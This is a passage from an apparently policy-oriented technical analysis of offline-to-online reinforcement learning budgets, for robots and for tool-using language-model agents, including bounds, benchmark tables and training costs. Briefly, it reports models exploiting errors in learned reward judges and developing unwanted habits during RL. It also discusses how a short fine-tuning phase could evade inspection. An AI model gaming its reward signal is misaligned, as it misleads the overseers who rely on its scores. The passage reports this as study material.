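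The formula assumes that p is the same in every episode, which is often false. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time might succeed from every starting position on one side of the table and from none on the other. It will then collect many successes, but none from the side it still needs to learn.

HIL-SERL, which learns from scratch on the real robot with help from human corrections, struggled when starting positions varied widely. Dong, Hung and colleagues found that the standard amount of training was not enough for it to begin learning the cube-picking task or the pool shot. It succeeded in 0 of 30 attempts on the cube and 1 of 30 on the pool shot, rising to 27 and 13 with additional samples. HIL-SERL had been highly reliable in its original tests, and Dong, Hung and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger range of starting positions in theirs. The comparison is still the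 most direct evidence from a physical robot of how much a pretrained policy helps, since their own method, which starts from one, reached 30 out of 30 on the cube in 14 minutes and on the pool shot in 18.

The first reward can also come sooner without a better policy. The simulated kitchen tasks reward each of the four jobs separately. If each job has a 10% chance of success, all four together succeed once in 10,000 episodes, but a given job brings its first reward after about 10. Simulated legged robots get some reward at every step for moving forward, so they hardly have to wait. Successful demonstrations in the replay buffer also help. The calculation matters most for someone who has a model's weights, a task with a single reward at the end, and no successful demonstrations.

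### Bounds on the number of online episodes

After a first success, the number of further episodes needed depends on what the fixed dataset already covers. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) works out this number for a simplified class of problems, in which a known list of features describes every pair of state and action, and rewards and transitions depend linearly on these features. The paper counts only online episodes. The goal is an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

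Their answer uses a coverage coefficient. In simplified form, after T online episodes it is

C(T) = max over policies π of U_T(π) / max((V* − V^π)², ε²)

V* is the value of the best policy, and V^π is the value of policy π. U_T(π) measures how poorly the offline data and the T new episodes together cover the situations π leads to. The learner chooses its exploration to make C(T) as small as possible. The number of online episodes it needs is the smallest T that brings C(T) below a fixed threshold at every step of the task. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give an algorithm that reaches this number, up to factors that depend on the length of the task, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee an ε-optimal policy with fewer.

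Suppose a robot can take ten routes through a building, tries one route per episode, and needs 100 trials to judge a route accurately enough. Without any data, it needs 1,000 episodes. If the dataset covers nine of the routes well, it needs only 100 episodes, all on the tenth route. Another million records of the first nine would not reduce that number. Clearly bad routes need fewer trials, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of a route's shortfall from the best one. A route that falls short by 0.5 needs only 1/25 as many trials as one that falls short by 0.1.

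This bound is for a guarantee, which is more than most people need. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano distinguish between finding a near-optimal policy and verifying that it is near-optimal, and they show that verification requires better coverage. Someone who wants a working robot can test the policy they have without proving that no better one exists. A score of 30 out of 30 is limited evidence, since a policy with a true success rate of 90% would achieve it about 4% of the time and one with a rate of 99% about 74% of the time. It makes a success rate below 90% unlikely but doesn't show that the policy is nearly perfect.

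#### When mixing old and new experience gains nothing

A result from the year before seems to contradict the idea that prior experience and online exploration work well together. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, considered a learner that has a reference policy μ and can also act in any other way it likes. They describe the quality of μ by

C* = max over steps, states and actions of d*(s, a) / d^μ(s, a)

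where d* and d^μ are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the reference policy, respectively, reach state s and take action a at a given step. C* is 1 if μ already behaves optimally. It is 50 if the optimal policy depends on some action in some state that μ gets to 50 times less often.

For a task with H steps, S states and A possible actions, Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of episodes on the order of

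H³ · S · min(C*, A) / ε²

The learner can reach this number by using whichever of two methods needs fewer episodes. It can run only the reference policy μ, save the rollouts and do offline RL on them, which takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes. Or it can ignore μ and explore from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε². With ten actions and a C* of 2, using μ cuts the number of episodes by a factor of five. With a C* of 50, μ doesn't help, and the learner should explore from scratch. In the worst case, combining the two methods can't take fewer episodes than the better one alone, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

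The two results don't contradict each other because they count data differently. Xie and colleagues count every rollout of μ as an episode, whereas Wagenmaker and Pacchiano don't count the dataset they start with. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that, in their setting, combining offline data with online interaction can beat both purely offline and purely online learning.

Which kind of accounting applies to a model trained under a commitment rule depends on whether the person fine-tuning it has the committed dataset. A developer who still has the dataset can reuse it and needs new episodes only for what it leaves out. An outsider who has the weights but not the data is in the position that Xie and colleagues describe, with a policy to run but no experience except what they generate from then on. If the policy is good only up to a certain point in the task, the outsider may still gain from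 combining its rollouts with exploration. Xie and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case that can need fewer episodes than either approach alone.

None of these formulas can be turned into minutes for a real robot, because S, the number of distinct states, is astronomical when the state is a camera image. Under the bound, a perfect reference policy saves at most a factor of A, while the calculation in the table above gave a factor of 10,000, because the two compare pretraining with different baselines. The bound uses the best possible online algorithm, which keeps track of what it hasn't tried and directs its exploration there. The first-success formula uses a policy that keeps trying in the same way until it happens to succeed, which is closer to how many practical methods explore when rewards are rare.

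#### The cost of mistakes along the way

Cal-QL comes with a different kind of bound. It limits the regret, which is the total reward lost during K online episodes compared with the best policy:

Reg(K) = Σ [V* − V^(π_k)], for k = 1 to K

If the best policy always succeeds and success brings a reward of 1, the regret is simply the expected number of failures. For an idealised version of Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most on the order of the smaller of two expressions:

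C · H · √(d · K · log|F|)

K · (V* − V^μ) + H · √(d_μ · K · log|F|)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- |F| is the number of different critics that training could produce, so log|F| grows with the size of the search.
- d measures how complicated the task is for those critics, and d_μ is the same measure for calibrated critics only. It is never larger than d.
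- C measures how far the optimal policy strays from what the data cover.
- V^μ, as before, is the value of the reference policy.

The expression with C grows with the square root of K, so four times as many episodes double the total regret and halve the average loss per episode. Poor coverage multiplies the whole expression by a larger factor. The other expression does not contain C, but it adds the gap between the best policy and the reference policy once for every episode.

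Suppose, ignoring hidden constants, that H√(d log|F|) is 5, d_μ equals d, C is 10, and the reference policy succeeds 5 percentage points less often than the best one. Over 10,000 episodes, the expression with C gives 10 × 5 × 100 = 5,000 failures, while the other expression gives 10,000 × 0.05 + 5 × 100 = 1,000. A good reference policy can therefore make up for narrow data, at least for a while. Over a million episodes, the gap alone would add 50,000 failures, and good coverage would begin to matter more.

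Regret follows the same pattern as the final scores. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, Cal-QL averaged 0.22 over the 11 tasks, IQL 0.38, CQL 0.41, and SAC without prior data 0.96. On the pen task, where CQL lost what it had learned offline, its regret was 0.86, compared with 0.11 for Cal-QL. For a physical robot, regret may matter as much as the final score, since each failure can drop an object or damage the gripper.

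### Measured budgets

The bounds show which quantities matter, but we need experiments to learn how large the budgets are. Besides EXPO-FT, two papers from 2026 are useful because they fix the amount of interaction in advance. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, allowed 160,000 or 320,000 steps on four simulated legged robots. They trained 16 candidate policies on each dataset, using four settings each of AWAC, IQL, Cal-QL and a fourth algorithm. In one test, they estimated from the fixed data which candidate was best and spent the whole budget fine-tuning it. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, went up to 750,000 and 1,000,000 steps and added mazes, robot arms, a swimmer and a double pendulum. In their equivalent test, they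 picked the candidate at random.

| Source | Task | Before | After | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong, Hung and colleagues | Insert a flower into a bottle (physical robot) | 14/30 | 30/30 | 14 minutes |
| Dong, Hung and colleagues | Flip a toy egg (physical robot) | 16/30 | 30/30 | 18 minutes |
| Dong, Hung and colleagues | Hang the second bulb of a light string (physical robot) | 21/30 | 30/30 | 35 minutes |
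| Dong, Hung and colleagues | Average of eight tasks (physical robot) | 20.5/30 | 30/30 | 19.1 minutes |
| Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues | Four legged robots (simulation) | 31.0 | 36.7 | 160,000 steps |
| Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues | Four legged robots (simulation) | 29.4 | 55.0 | 320,000 steps |
| Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai | Nine kinds of task (simulation) | 16.4 | 63.2 | 750,000 steps |
| Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai | Nine kinds of task (simulation) | 16.3 | 64.3 | 1,000,000 steps |

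In the simulated tasks, a random policy scores 0, and the best result any candidate could have reached within the budget scores 100. A larger budget raises that best result, so scores for different budgets are not strictly comparable. This is why the same policies start at 31.0 in one row and 29.4 in the next.

A million steps would take about 28 hours at the control rate of EXPO-FT, and less than three hours at 100 steps per second. The simulated policies therefore used up to 90 times as many steps as the average robot task, and finished much further from the maximum. The physical robots had several advantages. They started from a large pretrained model that already succeeded two times out of three, a person corrected them, and training continued until each task had converged. The simulated policies were small, most started out weak, and Bozkurt and his coauthors used a software library's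 default settings or simple variations on them. The robot figures show what a skilled team can achieve with a good starting policy, while the simulated figures are closer to what someone would get by choosing a recipe and doing little tuning.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With 160,000 steps, a one-legged hopper trained on data from a random policy went from 0.6 to 57.6. A two-legged walker trained on a mixture of mediocre and expert data fell from 22.7 to 6.1, and recovered to 28.0 only with twice as many steps. Another of the 16 candidates for that walker had scored 100 before any fine-tuning, so all those steps went into a policy that wasn't worth fine-tuning. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had reported similar collapses a few years earlier, along with slow learning when the online phase keeps using an algorithm designed for fixed data.

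#### Choosing which policy to train

Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues mostly avoided such losses by spreading the budget over the candidates. Their method works in rounds of 20,000 steps, half for training one policy and half for testing it. After each round, it extrapolates the recent trend in that policy's scores and adds a margin for uncertainty. It gives the next round to the candidate whose forecast plus margin is highest, so it soon switches away from a policy that stops improving.

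With this method, 160,000 steps were enough for a score of 85.0, while fine-tuning only the candidate that had looked best gave 36.7. Most of that advantage comes from choosing a better candidate. Using the same budget only to test the 16 candidates, without any fine-tuning, identified one that scored 78.5.

In the later paper, selection alone would not have helped much, because the best candidate before fine-tuning averaged only 28.6. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai reached 82.3 with a similar method and a million steps, so most of that improvement came from the online phase. The most extreme example is the mazes, where the pretrained policies averaged −13.3, worse than random movement. After fine-tuning, a policy picked at random reached 67.0, and active selection reached 97.3. As with Cal-QL, a low score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of the final score.

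Their method did worst with the swimmer and the four-legged ant, at 64.6 and 53.6. In these tasks, policies can go for a long time without improving visibly, so the method may use up its budget trying all the candidates. Changing only the random seed can also change how a policy develops. Anyone planning an online phase should therefore allow for several attempts. So should anyone estimating how soon a model could become dangerous after its committed run, since one failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that the next one will fail.

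### Whether to rely on the policy or the dataset

Some of the variation between results is predictable. WSRL, which discards the old data, clearly beats RLPD, which discards the pretrained policy, on a large simulated maze, but loses to it on the ball task. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference by comparing the pretrained policy's average return with the dataset's.

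| Regime | Pretrained policy compared with the data | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superior | Clearly better | Methods that stay close to the policy learn better |
| Comparable | About equal | Both kinds of method do about equally well |
| Inferior | Clearly worse | Methods that keep training on the old data learn better |

The reasoning is that fine-tuning has to preserve whatever is worth most while leaving room for change. Li, Ni and colleagues express this as a sum:

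best score = starting level + stability + plasticity

The starting level is the policy's score or the dataset's average, whichever is higher. Stability is the deepest fall below that level, as a negative number, and plasticity is the distance from the lowest point to the highest. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, the dataset averages 40%, and the success rate drops to 30% before climbing to 95%, the three add up to 60 − 30 + 65 = 95. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be evidence for the theory, but experiments can test the theory's predictions about which methods do better.

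The tests covered 63 settings: 21 combinations of dataset and task, each with three pretraining methods, including imitation. Each experiment used 10 random seeds. The prediction was right in 45 settings. In 15 it was off by one category, for example when it favored one of the two kinds of method but they tied. In the other 3, the result was the opposite of the prediction.

| Result of fine-tuning | Superior (32 settings) | Comparable (8) | Inferior (23) |
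| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods that stay close to the policy did better | **24** | 2 | 1 |
| About equal | 6 | **2** | 3 |
| Methods that keep the old data did better | 2 | 4 | **19** |

The bold numbers are the correct predictions. Always favoring the policy would have been right in only 27 of the 63 settings, so comparing average returns is informative. The comparison works when the average returns of the policy and the data differ greatly. In the comparable regime it was right in only 2 of 8 settings, which is no better than guessing, although 8 settings are too few to conclude much. All 63 settings are simulated, and the data always come from the same task.

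This result qualifies what WSRL seemed to show about keeping the training data secret. An outsider with only the weights has to rely on methods that stay close to the pretrained policy. Methods that use the old data did better in 25 of the 63 settings, mostly where the pretrained policy was worse than its own dataset. Withholding the data would probably slow the outsider down in those settings. It would do little in the superior regime, where the policy is already better than its dataset, and a developer who trains a model for release has good reason to aim for that regime.

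### When a short phase fails

Poor dataset coverage is the best documented cause of failure. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, each with a budget of 300,000 steps. On the simulated walker with data from a random policy, final scores ranged from 0.1 to 88.0, where 100 is roughly expert level, and seven of the eight methods stayed below 40. With data from the training history of a moderately good policy, the same methods scored between 88.6 and 119.9, so almost any of them was enough.

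The method that reached 88.0 was Shin and colleagues' own. It adds a step between the offline and online phases, in which the frozen policy collects some new experience and a second critic learns from both old and new data. The policy then follows a weighted average of the two critics. Poor coverage is therefore not a permanent barrier, and newer methods may overcome limits that held for earlier ones. Shin and colleagues also confirm that starting from a pretrained policy can hurt, since in some of their tests fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch with the old data in the buffer.

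In EXPO-FT's experiments on physical robots, online training helped little when it couldn't go beyond what the policy already did. DSRL, an earlier method, leaves the pretrained model unchanged and learns to steer the random noise from which the model generates each movement. This can make good movements more frequent but has great difficulty producing new ones. On four tasks, DSRL raised the average from 18.8 successes out of 30 to 19. EXPO-FT reached 30 on the same tasks with the same interaction time. It could adjust the policy's movements and learn from human corrections, and it isn't clear how much each of these contributed.

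A short online phase also fails without a usable reward, and if successes are rare, even a slightly unreliable reward can spoil it. The success detectors in EXPO-FT were right more than 95% of the time. Suppose a detector misclassifies exactly 5% of successes and 5% of failures. Over 1,000 attempts, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time earns 380 deserved rewards and 30 undeserved ones. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time earns about 10 deserved rewards and 50 undeserved ones, so it would mostly learn to produce failures that the detector misclassifies as successes. Pretraining therefore makes a crude reward good enough, as well as shortening the wait for the first success. Where success is hard for a program to recognise, a person has to score the attempts, and the human labour grows with every episode.

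Nearly all of these budgets are for the task that the data came from, so tasks unlike the data are the least explored case. EXPO-FT comes closest to an exception, because its model was pretrained on many other tasks. But where that model was too weak at the new task, it still needed demonstrations before the online phase. Online training then made a mediocre ability reliable. EXPO-FT's eight tasks took 153 minutes of robot data in total, and each needed its own camera setup, reward rule and training run. At that rate, a robot would need about 32 hours of data and a hundred rounds of human preparation to learn a hundred tasks, unless practice on some tasks also helped with the others.

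## From a text-trained language model to a tool-using agent

An online phase is much easier to arrange for a language model than for a robot, which needs new preparation for every task. A language model handles every task through text, so a developer can connect it to a search engine, a code editor or a customer database without changing the model.

### Next-word training as imitation

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights to maximise

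E[log π(next token | text so far)]

over a fixed collection of documents. Next-word training is therefore imitation, and the behaviour policy is everyone who wrote a document in the collection.

As in offline RL, the records show many people acting in many situations with varying skill, but the documents come without rewards. A forum post with a wrong fix for a bug counts as much in training as the post that solved it, unless the developer filters the collection. There is also usually no critic, although *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions systems that use conservative Q-learning to train a critic for choosing tools entirely from logs.

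A pretrained language model also learns to predict the environment's responses to actions. In a recorded terminal session, for example, it learns to predict the computer's output in the same way as the commands a person typed, but an agent only has to produce the commands.

Online fine-tuning of a language model usually starts from an imitation policy, without a critic or the pretraining documents. None of the robot experiments tested this combination.

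### Supervised examples, then rollouts with tools

Most developers first train the model on examples of tool use. *ParaAgent* (2026), a project on calling several tools in parallel, used 10,906 recorded rollouts to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The training objective covered only the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, not the tools' replies. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) had Kimi K2, a larger open-weight model, attempt a collection of software problems twice, and kept only the successful rollouts as examples.

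This supervised stage still trains the model to imitate fixed data, so a developer could commit to its examples in advance. Its main purpose is to raise the success rate before the online phase. Some developers skip it. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the starting model had trouble using a file-editing tool and checking its work with tests, and RL substantially improved both.

The model then begins to act. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, gives a clear definition of a rollout in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The agent receives a task x and takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Each action calls one or more tools, which return responses y₁, y₂ and so on. The policy chooses each action from everything that came before:

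π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

Given a bug report, the agent might search the code for an error message, read the file it finds, change two lines and run the tests. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), the software agent did this with a single tool that ran shell commands. Agents can also train with simulated tools, as ParaAgent did before using the actual programming interfaces in the final evaluation.

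At the end, a program scores the rollout. For software, the reward can depend on whether the project's tests pass, and for mathematics, on whether the final answer matches a known one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such rules for the first stage of its reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and added a reward for putting the reasoning between the correct markers. It avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because models learn to exploit the judge's errors. DeepSeek later used learned judges for helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them led the model to exploit them.

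Programmatic rewards also miss some unwanted behavior. During training, Cursor noticed that its model had started writing long trains of thought in code comments, and added rewards to correct such habits. Someone has to monitor the online phase even when a program does the scoring.

### The group-relative update

DeepSeek's update method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts at the same task. The policy makes G attempts, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is

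Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Like V(s) in the earlier sections, the group's mean estimates how well the current policy does from this starting point. The table shows the result for groups of four.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
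| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.9975 | 0.0043 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

In the first row, one of the four attempts fixed the bug. The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in that attempt and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, whether or not those tokens affected the outcome. If the successful attempt included a pointless search, the search also becomes more likely, until similar searches appear in enough failed attempts to cancel the increase.

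The full objective limits how far one batch can move the policy. In simplified form it is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the current weights divided by its probability when the model produced it. With ε = 0.2, the first term stops growing once a good attempt has become 20% more likely. The KL term penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek kept this penalty small (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point over a long run.

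When all four attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from the reward, as the third row shows. The formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. At that group size, a model with a 1% success rate gets no successes in about 85% of groups. At a 40% success rate, almost every group contains both successes and failures. The wait for the first success therefore matters as much here as it does for robots.

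The last row shows a flaw in dividing by the standard deviation. All four attempts are correct, but one loses 0.01 for being slightly too long, and its advantage is −1.73, as large in size as that of the only success in the first row. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give it −0.0075. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that three ways of scaling the advantages, including no scaling, performed about equally well, though on mathematics problems without Cursor's many small rewards.

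### How cheap the online phase can be

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the most striking claim about how little data fine-tuning can need. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

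Training on "one example" means training on one question, which the model can attempt many times. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 attempts per step. Some runs reached their best score after more than 1,800 steps, or nearly two million attempts.

The model also had little to learn from the problem itself. One example that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model already completed all the key steps with high probability, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. This value is closer to the true one than 12.8, the answer the reward counted as correct.

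A good part of the gain seems to come from format, such as finishing with a readable final answer. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with only a term that makes its output more varied, and no reward for correct answers, it still reached 63.4%. Training on another single problem brought the score to 64.0% after 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts, which looks like the same quick correction of format. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family, training on the sail problem raised the score only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

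A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one specially designed problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology too. Both studies show that an online phase can use very few questions, so an inspector looking for a large new dataset could miss the phase.

DeepSeek's figures allow a comparison with the cost of the base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,788,000 GPU hours for the base, or $5.576 million at $2 per hour. For R1, DeepSeek lists these costs at the same rate:

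| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero (RL only, no supervised examples) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating supervised data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is 5.3% of the cost of the base model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. During that run, its score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

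These figures cover only the final runs. The DeepSeek-V3 report says its total excludes earlier research and experiments. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, final training runs account for a small share of research computing at the three AI companies it examined. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this kind of experimentation in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The team ran each stage several times with different settings, because little theory exists to predict which would work, and needed about nine days in all. Developers who copy a published recipe can avoid much of this searching, so published run costs may be fairly accurate for them but understate what the first developer spent.

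R1 is also mainly a reasoning model. It scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. This gain is much smaller than the one in mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to the small amount of software engineering in its RL data.

#### Budgets for tool use

Published runs that train tool use on open-weight models are mostly smaller than DeepSeek's. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), one agentic run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 72 hours on four GPUs, which would cost about $1,150 at an assumed $4 per GPU hour. The 32-billion-parameter runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used 256 GPUs for 16 to 18 hours. *Rec-R1* (2025) trains a model for a much narrower task, helping with product recommendations. After 210 seconds on two GPUs, at a cost of $0.48, the model matched one trained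 on supervised examples for $15.60.

| Run | What the model practised | GPUs × time | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rec-R1 | Recommendation | 2 × 210 seconds | 0.12 |
| Context-Aware RL, 8B model | Agentic tasks | 4 × 72 hours | 288 |
| Correctness vs Efficiency, 32B model | Agentic coding | 256 × 16 hours | 4,096 |
| Correctness vs Efficiency, 32B model | Tool calls | 256 × 18 hours | 4,608 |
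| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mathematics, code, logic | 512 × 198 hours | 101,000 |

The hours are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differ in speed. The tool-call run also started from a model that had been through two rounds of RL and two of supervised training, which its row does not include.

The number of rollouts can also be small. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They made ten passes over 200 questions, with eight attempts per question in each pass, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. ParaAgent's online phase took 128 updates on 16 GPUs.

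Small runs often produce small gains. In everyday tasks such as placing orders and updating customer records, the success rate of the model in MCP-Universe RL rose from about 0.48 to 0.55, with a peak near 0.7 during training. Its responses grew from 1,000 to over 5,000 tokens as it learned to check the state of each application before acting, so each rollout took more compute. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the trained model was hardly better than the original on a single attempt.

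### What strong agents cost

Cursor's Composer 2, the best public example of a third party building a product this way, suggests much higher costs. Released in March 2026, it is a coding agent based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code, added a short supervised stage, and then ran RL in copies of its own product, with the same tools its customers use. The table compares Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2, both tested in Cursor's software.

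| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench (Cursor's internal tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixing) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, the benchmark closest to the training tasks. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on the bug-fixing test, and Composer 2 would show almost no improvement over that score. Kimi K2.5 could already use tools before Cursor started training it, so Composer 2 is an example of making a fairly good agent much better in one field.

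Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing power as the base model had needed, far more than 5%. Robinson's figure combines continued pretraining with RL, so the share of each is unknown.

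GPU hours also don't include the practice environments. Cursor ran each rollout in its own virtual machine with a full development environment. It built a system that can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 per second in each cluster. An outsider with a few GPUs could still train on small software projects, but not at this scale.

Moonshot welcomed the project and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). But Cursor's launch post had not named the base model, and the disclosure came after a developer found an internal identifier in Cursor's API, Particle.news reports. Even a prominent product can reach the public without a record of which weights it started from. Cursor later used the same recipe and starting weights for Composer 2.5, which came third in an independent ranking of coding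 agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

#### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues studied how RL performance grows with computing power, using more than 400,000 GPU hours in total. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU hours, about as many as DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, though on newer chips. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

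R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C hours of computing, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of hours needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU hours, and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 20,000 and 58% after 100,000. The last 80,000 hours add only six percentage points, compared with 20 for the first 5,000. Someone who needs only a moderately good policy can therefore stop early and use a small fraction of the compute needed for the best one.

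The ceiling depends on the method. In one experiment, calculating the model's final outputs with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Methods that looked better in short runs sometimes had a lower ceiling. If a safety test fine-tunes a model with little compute and its performance levels off, the plateau may reflect only the limit of the fine-tuning method. These experiments used mathematics and code without tools, so the curve for a tool-using agent could look different.

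#### The growing share of RL

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip and AI industries, described spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. That spending was already rising. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Ten times the R1 budget would be about half the cost of DeepSeek's base model.

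SemiAnalysis later claimed that OpenAI had used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress had therefore come only from post-training and more RL. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, and OpenAI publishes little about its training. Demand for training data has also shifted toward RL. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which prepares data for DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL.

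RL takes a lot of compute partly because each rollout provides little information. In pretraining, the model has a correct answer to learn from at every token, whereas a 10,000-token rollout that ends in a reward of 0 or 1 provides a single yes-or-no signal for all of its tokens. Long agentic tasks make this worse because each rollout takes more tokens and more time running tools.

The low and high figures are compatible because they are for different kinds of agent. A few hundred GPU hours can improve a capable open-weight model at one kind of task. A leading general agent seems to need far more, so much that the online phase is no longer a small addition to the base model's training. Under the commitment rule, the best agents would therefore be slow and expensive to make after the run, but useful specialised ones would not.

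### Whether RL adds abilities or brings them out

Researchers disagree about what the online phase contributes. Some think the base model can already solve the problems and RL makes it do so more often, while others think RL gives it new abilities. This affects what a developer could learn from testing a model at the end of a committed run, because abilities the model already has should show up if the tester tries enough times.

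The usual test of whether RL created an ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which follows the same formula as the wait for a robot's first success. Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time and the RL-trained model 60% of the time. At k = 64, the base model reaches 73% and the trained model nearly 100%, and with enough attempts both approach 100%. If RL had created the ability, the base model's pass@k would stay at zero for every k.

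According to Zhai and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the two curves do meet on mathematics. Yue's group concluded that RL shifts probability among solutions the base model could already produce. The one-example experiment supports this conclusion, since a problem about wind on a sail can't teach a model geometry and number theory. More recent work often agrees. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL is a sparse selection among policies and teaches the model no new capabilities. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached". It attributes this to the policy learning only from its own attempts, the huge number of possible actions, and the rarity of rewards.

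Zhai and colleagues suspected that tools change the answer. An agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to look up the director, then search for that person. An agent with one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. Zhai and colleagues therefore counted successes under two limits, the number of attempts k and the number of rounds of interaction T.

They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained to imitate 200 expert rollouts, and one trained with GRPO on the same 200 questions. Each version had 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once.

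| Problems | Original | After imitation | After RL | Gained and lost through RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

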